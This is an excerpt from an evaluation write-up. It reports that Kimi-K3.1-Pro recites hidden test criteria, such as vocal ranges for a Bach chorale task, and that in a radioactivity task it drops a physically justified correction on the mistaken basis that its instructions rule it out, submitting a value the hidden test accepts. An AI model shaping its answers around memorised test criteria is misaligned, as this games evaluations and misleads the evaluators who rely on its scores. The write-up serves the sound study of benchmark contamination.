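One task requires a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale but doesn't specify how high or low each voice may go. When asked for its instructions, Kimi-K3.1-Pro gave all four vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. A model could know typical ranges from music textbooks, so a single match might be an informed guess. A model prompted to list instructions may also invent plausible ones, and an automatic judge may count some of these as hits. The older model's hit rate gives a rough estimate of how often that happens, and the newer model's rate is much higher in both conditions.

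In another task, calculating radioactivity in food, Kimi-K3.1-Pro considered an extra correction while working normally. There was a physical reason to make the correction, but the model left it out on the mistaken basis that its instructions ruled it out. The value it submitted fell within the range that the hidden test accepts. Here the apparent knowledge of the test influenced the answer, and a list of recited rules alone could not have established that influence.

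A model could not easily learn rules this specific from a familiar layout or from practice on similar tasks, so they point to exposure to the content of the tests. The model might have trained on the test files themselves, on other agents' attempts that quoted them, or on discussions of the tasks, and the rules don't show which.
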